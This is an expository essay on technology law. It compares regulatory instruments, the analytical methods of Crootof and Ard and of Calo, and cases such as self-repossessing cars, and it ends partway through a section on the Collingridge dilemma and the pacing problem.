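# Technology law and its frameworks for restraining emerging technologies, with advanced AI as the main application

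## What technology law studies and which legal tools it compares

Technology law, often shortened to techlaw, is the study of how law and technology foster, restrict and otherwise shape each other. The technologies range from railways, cars and medicines to the internet, drones and artificial intelligence (AI). A rule that makes a company prove a medicine safe before selling it affects which medicines the company develops, and an invention can upset a rule by making easy something its drafters thought impossible. In a 2025 draft of their coursebook *Technology Law*, Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard illustrate this with a hypothetical teleporter. They suggest that it would ruin petrol stations and border controls, and that lawmakers could prepare for it by studying 16th-century shipping, for lessons on the spread of disease, and 3D printers, which weaken any rule that relies on the point of sale.

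Part of the field concerns restraint, meaning any legal measure that forbids, delays, limits or sets conditions on developing or using a technology. Law also promotes technologies, for example through patents and subsidies.

Legal technology, or legal tech, is the software that lawyers and courts use in their own work, and it is distinct from technology law. A lawyer who runs a program to sort through a client's emails is using legal technology, while one who asks whether judges may rely on a program when they sentence offenders is doing technology law. Universities often blur the distinction. Fish and Haskell (2022), in *Law and Technology in the US Law School Industry*, searched the websites of all 197 accredited American law schools for terms including both "e-discovery", the handling of electronic evidence in lawsuits, and "cybersecurity". They remark that people speak of "law and technology"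 as if it were a recognisable field, and that digital technology can serve as a buzzword for winning support inside an institution.

Technology law also differs from the law of a single industry, such as telecommunications law. Crootof explains in the University of Richmond's *A new framework for understanding technology law* (2026) that technology law is more than the law governing AI, social media or cybersecurity, because very different inventions raise the same legal questions. One product can also raise questions in several branches of law. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a court may have to decide whether the company committed a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. If its advice helps someone carry out a mass shooting, the question is whether the company is an accessory to a crime.

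Scholars publish this work in specialist journals, including the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* and *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Teaching materials long focused on particular technologies or older legal subjects. James Grimmelmann's casebook *Internet Law*, for example, had reached its tenth edition by 2020. Crootof and Ard published *Technology Law* in September 2026. The University of Richmond, where Crootof teaches, describes it as the first open-access coursebook for the field as a whole. The book's examples include railways, smartphones and imaginary machines.

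Technology law scholarship grew out of the early internet. Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, traces it to Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica" (1998), on how governments might act through the design of networks and technical standards, and Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Cohen objects that later scholars mostly asked how law should respond to technology and seldom asked how technology was changing courts and agencies. For instance, companies now settle many small disputes through their own online systems, which do not usually produce published opinions that a later litigant could cite.

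### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that no such subject existed. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) takes its title from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse".

Easterbrook argued that a subject joining law to another field should illuminate the whole of law to deserve a course. Law and economics did so at Chicago, where the teachers could have held posts in leading economics departments. He said that nobody at the conference had comparable standing in computer science. In his view, lawyers who combine two fields they know poorly get the worst of both, and their beliefs about computers are likely to be false.

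He then argued that the best way to learn law is to study general subjects. Courts decide cases about horse sales, horses that kick people, racing licences and veterinary care, but a course that collected them all would be shallow, because a kick belongs with other injuries and a sale with other sales. Even a student planning to enter the horse trade would do better to study property, torts and commercial transactions. Similarly, he thought a lawyer who wants to understand property in cyberspace should first develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

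His remaining premises concern the speed of technological change. He said that whatever he knew about cyberspace would be out of date within five years, so fitting the law to it was futile. He added that lawyers had not yet dealt even with the photocopier. A divided appeals court had recently held that a company's researchers infringed copyright by copying journal articles. In an earlier case another court had ruled the other way, and the Supreme Court had split four to four when it reviewed that ruling. He argued that if judges could not settle the rules for a technology everybody understood, they had little chance with one that was changing so fast. Scholars now use the term "pacing problem" for the general claim that technology changes faster than law can respond.

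Easterbrook drew a policy from these premises as well as a view of the curriculum. His advice to lawmakers was to do "By and large, nothing", and after that, to keep applying existing law. He allowed three exceptions. Lawmakers should make unclear rules clear, create property rights where none exist (he had internet domain names in mind), and help people to bargain, for instance through a technical convention for attaching terms for copying and payment to each file. Since legislators often err, he wanted them to begin with arrangements that private parties could easily reverse. He would therefore give authors the right to control electronic distribution, because an author can always waive that right, but authors and readers who have no contract with one another can hardly recreate it once a statute has abolished it.

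The policy depends heavily on bargaining. Easterbrook modeled it on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, in which people who hold clear rights and can negotiate easily will trade their way to a good result without officials having to know what that result is. This fits copyright fairly well, because authors and readers can deal with each other, but it fits badly where a technology may injure strangers who have no contract with its maker and may not know they are at risk. His preference for reversible mistakes carries over to such technologies better than his preference for inaction, since leaving a technology alone can also have results that nobody can undo.

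In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) accepted the test that a course should illuminate the whole of law and argued that a course on cyberspace law passes it. He distinguished four constraints on behaviour. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through price. The fourth is architecture, the physical world as people find it or have built it. A wall, for example, stops a snoop without any threat. Online, the counterpart is code, the software and hardware that determine whether a visitor needs a password or can send an encrypted message.

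One of Lessig's examples concerns pornography. A ban on sales to children works fairly well in a shop, where the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. The same ban failed online in the 1990s because websites received identical requests from adults and children. Many people concluded that governments could not regulate the internet at all. Lessig replied that the internet's design was a human choice and that governments could push for a different one, such as one in which browsers signal that the user is a minor and reveal nothing else.

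Two of his lessons apply well beyond the internet. The first is that a government that regulates through design should choose a design that serves its purpose and little more. Digital certificates showing every user's name, age and citizenship would also keep children away from adult sites, but they would make many other kinds of control possible. The second is that a government should be open about regulating this way. If a chat room admits only 23 people, users tend to assume the limit is a fact of nature, although a programmer could as easily have written 230. Officials who act through code can therefore avoid the political consequences of their choices.

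In the published introduction to his article, Lessig wrote that he was not defending the law of the horse and that other specialised fields would not have yielded the same insight. That limit on his claim is hard to defend, because his own examples of regulation by architecture include a speed bump, and he granted that physical space and cyberspace differ in degree. Cohen objects separately that Lessig's scheme is too flat and treats the four forces as different in kind when in practice they shape one another. Lessig did note that markets depend on property and contract law, so the objection weakens the scheme more than it weakens the observation that design constrains people.

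Crootof and Ard take a middle position that they think both men missed. They agree with Easterbrook that a separate "law of" each new invention has limited value, and with Lessig that a particular technology can reveal something about law in general. They study how law relates to technologies of all kinds. With AI, for example, criminal lawyers study sentencing algorithms, patent lawyers study inventions made with AI, and specialists in the law of armed conflict study autonomous weapons. All of them have to ask whom to regulate, when to act, whether a ban is possible and how to write a rule that will last. A specialist who stays inside one subject has to start from scratch each time. Health law and environmental law also cut across the traditional subjects, and few lawyers now object to them.

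Crootof and Ard reply to the premise about ignorance that nobody can predict all the effects of any technology, old or new, and that lawmakers should treat their answers as provisional and revisit them. On this view, the field does not depend on deciding which technologies are "exceptional" enough to need new law, which scholars dispute. It is harder to show that comparing technologies leads to better rules. Crootof and Ard concede that someone who had never heard of their method could reach the same conclusions on a given problem, but they expect that fewer people will have to work everything out from scratch.

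### The range of instruments

Comparing regulatory instruments, which are legal tools for changing conduct, requires a common list. The lawyer Anthony Ogus, of the University of Manchester, provided one of the standard arrangements in *Regulation* (1994). Its chapters on social regulation run from rules about information, through standards, to prior approval, roughly in order of increasing interference. Outright prohibition adds one more step. Liability and taxes are outside this order because neither forbids anything. People may go ahead, but they pay if they cause harm or do what is taxed.

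*Regulatory Institutions and Structures* (Ogus, 2001) describes the purpose of all these tools as reducing harm efficiently rather than eliminating it. Regulators should tighten a rule until the next pound spent on prevention, enforcement and paperwork would avert only a pound's worth of harm. If *B* is the benefit of reducing harm by an amount *q*, and *C* is the full cost of doing so, the best *q* is where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, *B′(q) = C′(q)*. The tools differ in who has to find that point and who suffers when they miss it.

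Taxi regulation includes everyday examples of most of the range of legal tools. The first four examples below come from *Comparing Regulatory Systems* (Ogus, 2002), which surveyed how different countries regulate taxis.

| Instrument | Everyday example | What the state must know in advance | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information rule | New Zealand taxis display their fares inside and outside the cab | Which facts customers need | Customers who miss or misread the notice |
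| Standard | Seattle drivers may wear shorts only if they reach to within two inches of the kneecap | Which result or method is good enough | Firms if the standard is pointless or too strict, users and bystanders if it is too weak |
| Prior approval | London cab drivers pass a test of knowledge before they can work | How to judge each applicant | Applicants and their customers if officials are slow or refuse wrongly, the public if they approve wrongly |
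| Prohibition | Some American cities ban shared taxi rides between strangers | That the activity as a whole does more harm than good | Everyone who would have gained from the activity |
| Liability | An injured passenger sues the taxi firm | Very little, since a court examines the facts afterwards | Victims who cannot prove or afford a claim |
| Tax | Smokers pay a tax on tobacco | How much harm each unit does | Payers if the rate is too high, those who suffer the harm if it is too low |

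Stricter legal tools do not always require the state to know more. Officials who require a label do not have to decide how much safety is worth paying for, because buyers decide that. Officials who write a specification standard, which prescribes a material or method, need much more knowledge because they must be confident that they have chosen the right technique. Ogus warns that such standards go out of date very quickly. A performance standard, which sets a result and lets firms choose the means, requires less technical knowledge from the regulator but can be harder to monitor. Under prior approval, applicants have to satisfy the agency, so they take on part of the work of producing evidence. Under a prohibition, officials do not have to study individual cases, but they must make a single large judgement about all of them.

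An agency can set a tax if it can estimate the damage, even without knowing what prevention would cost each firm. But without knowing those costs, it cannot predict how much damage will remain, so in practice, as Ogus notes, it has to set a rate, watch what happens and adjust. This works for harm that occurs in small, repeated amounts but is poorly suited to harm that might occur all at once.

The tools also differ in timing, since prior approval applies before harm occurs (*ex ante*) and damages apply afterwards (*ex post*). Acting afterwards lets the state learn from events, and Ogus holds that anyone who proposes regulation should first show that private lawsuits fail to solve the problem. Lawsuits often do fail, because a person will not sue if the lawsuit costs more than the loss, even when thousands of others have lost the same amount. With advanced technology, the victim may also be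 unable to discover or prove what caused the injury. For possible catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, Ogus accepts that scrutiny beforehand can be worth its considerable expense.

Errors of either kind can last a long time, because the people who gain from a rule have reason to defend it. A 1983 study cited by Ogus found that some American cities had not changed their number of taxi licences since the 1930s. Owners could usually sell these licences, and the price reflected the profits from keeping competitors out. The bans on shared rides date from around the First World War and apparently served to protect streetcars. Too little regulation can persist in the same way when it benefits a few well-organised companies and harms many people who each have little at stake. Crootof and Ard therefore ask which group would have to campaign for a change if a decision to wait or to act early turned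 out badly.

Dividing regulation into six instruments is a simplification. *A Taxonomy of Regulatory Forms* (Xie and Pérez, 2018), which presents a scheme developed at George Washington University, lists 36 instruments in four broad categories: economic regulation, social regulation, transfers and administrative rules. It lists what Ogus treats together as prior approval under several names, including occupational licences, environmental permits and the approval of medicines before sale. Some instruments fall between Ogus's categories. Under a pre-market notice, for example, a manufacturer must tell the regulator about a product before making it but need not wait for permission. The taxonomy uses "prohibitions" only for bans without exceptions, such as the American ban on the pesticide DDT, although lawyers also use the word for bans that allow some exceptions.

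Xie and Pérez call their list comprehensive, and four coders applied it to more than 700 parts of the US federal code of regulations with a high rate of agreement. Those parts all concerned agriculture, so the test is weak evidence of how well the scheme fits other industries. The list omits liability, presumably because they set out to classify regulations, and private lawsuits rest on a different body of law. Three of the 36 forms, such as passages that only define terms or describe how an agency is organised, restrain nobody outside government. Ogus's shorter range is easier to use when choosing among ways to restrain a technology, and the longer list helps a lawmaker check for milder variants they may have overlooked.

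### How an advanced AI model is made and supplied

Any of these instruments must apply to an AI model at some stage between chip manufacturing and use. A few companies design the most capable AI chips, and fewer still can manufacture them. A developer buys or rents many thousands of these chips in data centres and uses them for training, in which software passes large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Further training turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Engineers measure the scale of training by the number of arithmetic operations, and some lawmakers have used such a number, for example 10^26, as a compute threshold above which legal duties begin. The internal numbers that result from training are called the model weights. They are stored in computer files, and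 anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Before releasing a new model, developers usually test it and use it internally for work such as programming and research. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use, which matters most for a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. The developer may then publish the weights, after which other people can copy and modify them and nobody can reliably recall them. Alternatively, it may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, either directly to users or to companies that build the model into their products. The developer can then still monitor what customers do, refuse some requests, and change or withdraw the model.

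## How scholars analyse a new technology step by step

Before lawmakers choose an instrument, they have to work out what legal problem a technology raises. Daniel Gervais, in a 2026 review of Ryan Calo's *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025) for the online journal Jotwell, writes that scholars relied on intuition and analogy for decades. Two methods now divide the work into steps. Crootof and Ard start from doubts about the law in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), and their coursebook follows the same order. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, starts from the technology in his book.

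### Starting from the legal uncertainty

Crootof and Ard sort legal doubts into three kinds. Application uncertainty concerns what the law is, specifically whether and how an existing rule covers a thing, person or activity. Normative uncertainty concerns what the law should be, and arises when a rule may no longer serve its purpose. Institutional uncertainty concerns who should decide.

A self-driving car on a motorway raises all three questions. A lawyer first asks whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to it. If it does, the lawyer asks what the limit is for. A limit that allows for slow human reactions may be pointless for a computer, while one meant to save fuel makes as much sense as before. The third question is who should decide. Courts can extend the old rule but have no general power to legislate, legislatures know less about the subject than agencies do, and an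 agency that understands road safety may know little about robots. People who argue about technology often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. For example, one may be asking whether Uber drivers are employees under current law, while the other is asking whether they should be.

Application uncertainties can be gaps, where it is unclear that any law applies, or overlaps, where several laws apply and may conflict. American law has a gap for guns made at home. Federal statutes mainly control the sale and transfer of guns, because few people had the money and skill to make a working one themselves, and the licensing duty does not cover people who make guns for their own use. 3D printers have removed much of that obstacle. An overlap appeared after a 1998 statute banned trade in tools for decrypting copyrighted works. Congress expected the tools to be physical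 devices, but hackers posted decryption code on the internet, just as courts were beginning to treat code as speech under the First Amendment. In the first case under the statute, the court upheld the ban but had to acknowledge that code is both a working tool and a form of expression.

Whether a problem counts as a gap or an overlap depends partly on who is describing it. Crootof and Ard borrow an example from a colleague, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks his students to imagine that someone invents the houseboat in a world with one body of law for houses and another for boats. A lawyer who sees an overlap will look for the better fit among the existing rules, while one who sees a gap is more likely to ask for a new rule. Smart speakers raise the same difficulty. If the manufacturer switches off the voice service remotely, the buyer's warranty claim may depend on whether a court regards the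 speaker as a good, a service or something new.

A legally defensible reading of whether a rule applies to a new technology can still produce a bad result. A group of experts on the law of war concluded that the ban on attacking civilian objects does not protect civilian data, because data is neither visible nor tangible. On their reading, an army may not destroy a bank branch but may destroy the bank's records. Crootof and Ard call such a rule underinclusive, since it covers less than its purpose requires. The Audio Home Recording Act, an American statute on copying music, was also underinclusive. Its drafters left out computer hard drives, so it did not cover MP3 players, and it was obsolete in less than six years. Other rules become overinclusive, covering more than their purpose requires. American truck drivers must stop for ten hours a day to rest, and the same rule could delay driverless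 trucks, which do not need rest.

Lawmakers sometimes resolve institutional uncertainty by creating a new institution. Congress wanted to control railway shipping rates, but it lacked the economic expertise to set them and doubted that ordinary courts would act quickly or competently enough, so in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The opposite problem arises when many regulators could oversee the same technology. By one count, more than ten American agencies could have authority over the software in a John Deere tractor.

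After identifying which uncertainty is at issue, the analyst chooses between a permissive and a precautionary stance. A permissive stance presumes against new rules until someone shows harm, while a precautionary one presumes in favour of restriction until someone shows safety. Crootof and Ard make this choice a separate step because people usually make it without noticing, even though it determines who will later have to campaign for a change.

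The last step is to stretch existing law, which is by far the most common response, write new law or, in rare cases, rebuild the whole regime. Both permissive and precautionary stances can lead to either old or new law. Congress was being permissive when it wrote new law to shield websites from liability for what their users post. A military lawyer can be precautionary with an old rule, by reasoning that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covers an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The response also depends on who is making it, since a judge can usually only stretch existing law, while a legislature can write new law.

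### How an analogy steers the result

A lawyer can stretch a rule to cover a new technology by arguing that the technology resembles something the rule already covers. Crootof and Ard use a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court in 2014 to show how much depends on the comparison. The company Aereo rented small antennas to subscribers, and its equipment recorded broadcast television and sent it to them over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared this to a home antenna and a video recorder, both of which were lawful. The majority of the Court compared it to cable television and found that Aereo had infringed copyright. The dissenting judges compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which implied that the customers were responsible for any unlawful copying. Each comparison matched some features of the service and ignored others.

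A technology's name can also affect who seems responsible for harm. After a crash, the term "driverless car" suggests that the responsible person is missing, while "self-driving car" suggests that the vehicle acted, which draws attention away from the companies that designed and sold it.

Crootof and Ard, drawing on the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, advise lawyers to look for a technology's legally salient characteristics, the traits that matter for the particular rule in question. The fact that wagons and cars both have four wheels may matter to a rule about axles but not to a speed limit. In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that a statute on the forfeiture of wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas did not cover a car. A judge who focuses on the type of vehicle will reach that result, but one who focuses on the statute's purpose of keeping liquor out might decide that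 the car is covered.

A careless comparison can produce a rule that nobody can follow. Naval agreements of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to secure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship, but submarines have no room to take the crew on board.

Advocates can also influence the outcome by choosing whether to ask which existing category a technology fits or whether it fits any. Labour groups and companies that argue over whether gig workers are employees or independent contractors are both asking the first question, so the answer will be an existing category. Someone who says that gig workers fit neither category is asking for new law. For autonomous weapons, Crootof's answer depends on the legal problem. She argues that the ordinary law of weapons can govern much of their use, but that accountability for their accidents needs new law. These weapons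 act independently, but the threat of punishment cannot deter them, and the closest comparisons, child soldiers and animals used in combat, cannot be individually liable under international criminal law.

Some scholars would give up analogies for new technologies. Crootof and Ard think lawyers cannot do without them. They ask lawyers to state why they chose a comparison, admit what it hides and revisit it as the technology changes. That advice would help expose the weaknesses of a comparison like the one between submarines and warships. It would have helped less in the Aereo case, where the judges explained their reasons openly and still disagreed about which resemblance mattered.

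### Starting from the technology

Calo's method begins with three illusions that he thinks technology creates in lawyers' minds. The first is that technology is inevitable. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), Calo says he starts his undergraduate course with the Amish because they accept a new device only if it suits their values. Legislators also tend to assume that the version in front of them is the only one possible. At Google's urging, Nevada passed an early law that defined a driverless car as one in which a computer does what a driver would do. Makers of luxury cars then realised that the definition covered automatic lane correction and self-parking, and within a year Nevada had to repeal the law and start again.

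Calo's other two illusions are that no one is responsible for what a technology does and that nobody can govern it. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, explains that Calo calls the first "hidden will" because a person who designed or controls a device takes part in events without being present. One remedy is to concentrate responsibility on a definite party, for example through strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. People who believe technology is ungovernable claim that it is too complicated or changes too fast for lawmakers. Wu replies that both difficulties are real but that governments react to them differently. The European Union has regulated anyway, with imperfect results, while the United States has more often treated them as reasons to hold back.

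The four steps are meant to counter these illusions. They are definition, envisioning, analysis and intervention.

In the definition step, the analyst decides how broadly to define the technology, which features are essential to it and which set it apart from others. Calo's example is a Senate aide whose senator wants to know what to do about augmented reality, which adds digital images to a person's view of the world. The term covers the game Pokémon Go, the displays in fighter jets and the ghosts in a theme-park haunted house, and the aide has to know which the senator is worried about.

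Envisioning means working out how the technology will affect people's lives, including the lives of people who never use it, how the gains and losses will be distributed, and how soon the effects will arrive. Calo considers this the hardest step. To support it, he mainly uses the concept of an affordance, a term from the psychology of perception for something an object allows a person to do. He also draws on scenario planning and on technology assessment, a kind of official forecasting that the United States largely abandoned in the 1990s.

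In the analysis step, the analyst examines the law against a stated normative baseline, the standard for judging outcomes good or bad. Calo offers three baselines, under which an analyst may want to restore the situation before the technology arrived, advance a goal people already held, such as efficiency, or argue for a new state of affairs the technology has made possible. In the intervention step, the analyst surveys the available legal and political measures, which Calo calls the solution space, and defends a choice among them.

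Calo's own work on augmented reality shows the steps leading to a proposal. As Gervais describes it, Calo noticed that tort law concentrates on physical contact, but a digital overlay can injure people without touching them, by changing what they perceive. He proposes that courts treat altering a person's perceived surroundings as a wrong for which the victim can sue.

### A car that repossesses itself

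In February 2023 the US Patent Office published an application by Ford for a system to repossess vehicles. In one version, a computer instructs a self-driving car to drive to a repossession site after its owner has missed payments. Snopes reported that Ford had no plans to use the system, and Ford abandoned the application late that year, according to the Rossmann Group wiki page *Ford repossession patent*. American law already allows a lender to take back a car without going to court if, as *Legal Implications of the Self Repossessing Automobile* (2023) explains, the lender does not breach the peace.

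In *Remote Repossession*, Crootof (2024) used the method she had developed with Ard to analyse the case. She began with an application uncertainty, which was how the old rule applies when no repossession agent turns up. She resolved it by asking how best to preserve the rule's purpose, which is to protect public safety. A car that drives itself away removes the risk of a fight on the driveway, but it could injure the owner, damage the owner's property, or injure passers-by with nobody obviously responsible. Studying other technologies helped here, because they too have tended to shift blame from the people best able to prevent an accident to the people closest to it.

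A conventional legal article would have ended with advice to judges on how to read the rule. *Technology Law* recounts that Crootof looked for further uncertainties and found interests that have little to do with safety. Borrowers may have had a right against intrusions, a right to some process and human contact before losing a car, and a right to be free of foreseeable harm from a company's remote interference. She calls these structural rights. Nobody had needed to write them down while repossession required a person to come and fetch the car. At the second step, she concluded that the case called for precaution and that legislators should write these rights into law early, because a judge who decides one lawsuit at a time is badly placed to consider all the rights.

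Applied to the same facts, the definition step of Calo's method would require an analyst to decide whether the subject is Ford's design, any self-driving repossession, or every product that a company can control after selling it. The analyst would also separate the essential features, a connection to the lender and the ability to move without a driver, from Ford's design choices. For example, the same connection could be used to arrange a phone call with a person before the car moves. The envisioning step would consider the people affected: a borrower who missed payments because of a lost job or a medical bill, a repossession agent who loses work but avoids confrontations, and other borrowers, who might get cheaper loans if repossession cost less. The analysis would then depend on the baseline.

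| Baseline | What the analyst would ask | Rule it might support |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier situation | What protection did borrowers have when an agent had to come in person? | A human being must contact the borrower before the car moves |
| Advance an existing goal, here efficiency | Do cheaper loans and fewer confrontations outweigh the new accidents and mistaken seizures? | Lenders may use the system but pay for the harm it causes |
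| Argue for a new state of affairs | What should buyers be able to expect of any product that stays connected to its seller? | A general limit on remote interference with things people have bought |

Crootof and Ard's method is better for identifying rights that existed only because something used to be difficult, and for considering whether a court or a legislature should protect them. Calo's is better for showing that the design could have been different, and it requires the analyst to state whose idea of a good outcome they are using. The phrase "self-repossessing car" is also an example of his second illusion, because it leaves out the lender who orders the repossession.

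### The quarrel over exceptional technologies

In his method, Calo still asks what is new about a technology, a question that Crootof and Ard deliberately leave out of theirs. The disagreement goes back to his article *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), in which he argued that robotics was an exceptional technology because its essential features would force systematic changes in the law and its institutions. He named three such features. Robots can act physically on the world (embodiment), they can behave in ways their programmers did not foresee (emergence), and people respond to them as something between a thing and a person (social valence). In 2014, he had proposed a federal robotics commission.

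Meg Leta Jones objected in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018) that this approach gives too much weight to a technology's design and too little to how people use it. She added that scholars who think technology drives law will always find law lagging behind, and so accept being somewhat irrelevant.

Crootof and Ard object that studying only the hard cases gives a false picture of the law. Nobody doubts that the speed limit for last year's Honda Civic applies to this year's, because safety standards, traffic enforcement and product liability already work together. A scholar who looks only at robots will not learn how that arrangement handles change. Old technologies can also raise new problems when people use them differently. Novelty can also distract. The apps of Uber and Lyft, for example, draw attention away from the fact that the companies provide transport.

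Calo has since moved some way towards his critics. He told Hendrix that he does not think technology differs from other social facts, such as religion, but that the widespread perception that it does is exceptional. They still differ on where to look first. Salience is the better guide for a court, which needs to know which traits a particular rule depends on. Hearing that all technologies raise uncertainties is less helpful to a legislature that can examine only a few a year. Crootof and Ard leave the analyst to judge which ones are worth exploring, while novelty is at least a rough reason to look.

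Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), propose studying how a technology affects the legal system itself. They call a technology legally disruptive only if it can displace basic legal assumptions, undermine legal principles or distort how the whole system works. Law may then be developed, displaced or destroyed. They want this model to replace the usual practice of debating each use of AI separately, such as weapons, cars and fake videos.

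Liu and colleagues' main example is the deepfake, a realistic video or recording made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned deepfakes in non-consensual pornography, and California and China adopted rules of their own. Liu and colleagues argue that legislators were responding to publicity and visible symptoms, and that cruder fakes and machine-written text might do as much political damage. Many people also hoped that software could detect deepfakes. Early detectors looked for faces that did not blink, but within months new software produced faces that blinked. Liu and colleagues think the greater danger may be that people stop trusting any recording, which would also let politicians dismiss genuine ones as fake. Better detectors would do little to prevent either problem.

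The example is a good argument against assuming that the first visible harm is the whole problem. Liu and colleagues also favour a single approach to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and trading software, but the case for that is weaker. These systems raise some of the same questions, such as who is responsible for a decision that no human made. But a pedestrian, an enemy soldier and an investor have different claims to legal protection, and the purpose of a rule determines which traits of a system matter. A narrow law can also be worth having before the general theory is finished, as a law against fake pornography may be for its victims.

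### Doctrine, policy and design

Some disagreements about a technology come from different ideas of what law is for. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword, in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), distinguishes three mindsets. A coherentist wants to keep legal doctrine consistent and asks how a new case fits established principles. A regulatory instrumentalist asks which rule would best achieve a policy goal and cares less about whether it matches older doctrine. A technocrat looks for a way to make breaking the rule impossible by design.

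For the repossessing car, a coherentist would ask what counts as a breach of the peace when there is no agent to breach it. An instrumentalist would ask which rule gives borrowers affordable loans with few injuries and mistakes. A technocrat might require software that keeps the car parked whenever someone is inside. A scholar's mindset probably influences the first step of Crootof and Ard's method, since coherentists tend to see overlaps between existing rules and instrumentalists more readily see a gap.

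The technocratic mindset extends Lessig's point that code can regulate behaviour. Brownsword expects regulators to rely increasingly on technical measures. As Liu and colleagues note, that would shrink the role of law and of the legal procedures that keep power in check. Ford's design would have given a private company the same kind of control. A repossession agent at the door might have listened to a borrower whose bank had lost the payment, but under Ford's design the borrower could object only after the car had gone.

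### Whether the methods tell a lawmaker what to do

Calo's reviewers generally welcome his method but find gaps in it. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, observes that it rests largely on the concept of affordances. Calo mentions feminist theory and political economy, but his steps make little use of either. Gervais suggests that some readers will want more on power and inequality. The two criticisms are related, because an analyst who asks what a device lets people do may not ask who had the power to decide what it would do. Calo's envisioning step partly answers the objection by covering how gains and losses are distributed. Crootof and Ard give more attention to political power by asking who would have to campaign for a change.

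Wu objects that Calo treats the choice as one between government intervention and none, and so neglects rules that other people make. Reddit moderators, for example, were among the first to make organised rules about AI-generated content, to protect their communities. The repossession case supports Wu, since Ford itself dropped the application. The criticism also applies to Crootof and Ard, because their definition of a legal actor leaves out those who exert only social or market pressure. Wu also suggests working in the opposite direction, by collecting the laws that already mention a technology, judging how well they have worked and asking what they show about how legislators understand it. This method would suit a subject with many laws to compare, such as driverless cars, better than an invention that no law yet mentions.

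Neither method ranks the regulatory instruments. Michael Madison, who reviewed Crootof and Ard's article for Jotwell in 2021, called it a field guide and doubted that it could be used to decide a particular case. He noted that they had not applied the whole framework to a single example and had left the comparison of courts, legislatures and agencies for another paper. Crootof's study of repossession has since supplied the example, but it ends by arguing for new legislation, which could mean a ban, a licence, a standard or a liability rule. The precautionary stance narrows the choice only a little, since Crootof and Ard say that a lawmaker could implement it through a ban, a moratorium or a duty to prove safety first.

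Calo's intervention step requires a choice of legal instrument, but the analyst must supply most of the reasons. His diagnosis does give a reason for strict liability where a technology hides the person responsible. For other choices, a lawmaker needs a comparison like Ogus's, of what the state must know in advance and who suffers if it is wrong. With the repossessing car, liability might be enough if the car's records show who gave the order and the lender can pay for the damage. If an injured pedestrian could not find out whether the lender, the carmaker or the software was at fault, a statute could make the lender liable for all three. Neither rule would do much for a borrower who loses a job because the car drove away by mistake, who would be helped more by a rule that the lender must make contact beforehand than by damages a year later.

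## When to act and who must prove the danger or the safety

A lawmaker who wants to prevent harm, not just compensate for it, has to act before anyone can be sure how a technology will turn out. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could easily change a technology but do not know enough about its bad effects to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

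Internet-connected devices are a recent example. Crootof and Ard point out that lawmakers set no security rules for them at the start, so hackers can now break into many home appliances, voting machines and satellites. The weakness is well known, but households and governments are unwilling to pay to replace so much equipment.

Collingridge thought that technologies are hardest to change when they take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise buildings, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Competition makes change harder still, because firms or countries racing to perfect one design stop exploring alternatives. His main remedy was to keep mistakes easy to find and correct, a property he called corrigibility, and he put less trust in better forecasts. An electricity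 system with many small power stations is more corrigible than one with a few huge ones, but it loses some economies of scale.

The dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared it with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may emit a well-understood pollutant, which regulators can limit without understanding the process. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a nuclear disaster, but regulators had few plants to watch and met little political opposition to strict safety rules, so they could insist on several layers of protection. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people at first and may eventually cause 4,000 deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010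 alone. Parson accepts that a few decades of low casualties cannot settle how safe a system is when its worst accidents are very rare.

Regulators have struggled more when no one knew in advance how a technology could do harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, once thought benign, were already in wide use when two chemists showed in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Parson also expects trouble where a technology's effects depend mainly on how people choose to use it, or where one name covers many different things, and gives AI as an example of the latter. Even successful regulation mostly came late. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and acting that late is acceptable only if the damage is neither sudden nor permanent.

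### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is more concerned with the pacing problem, the gap in speed between technology and law. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he said that regulators traditionally look at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise issues such as privacy and autonomy. His earlier chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes legislatures as gridlocked and courts as glacial, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

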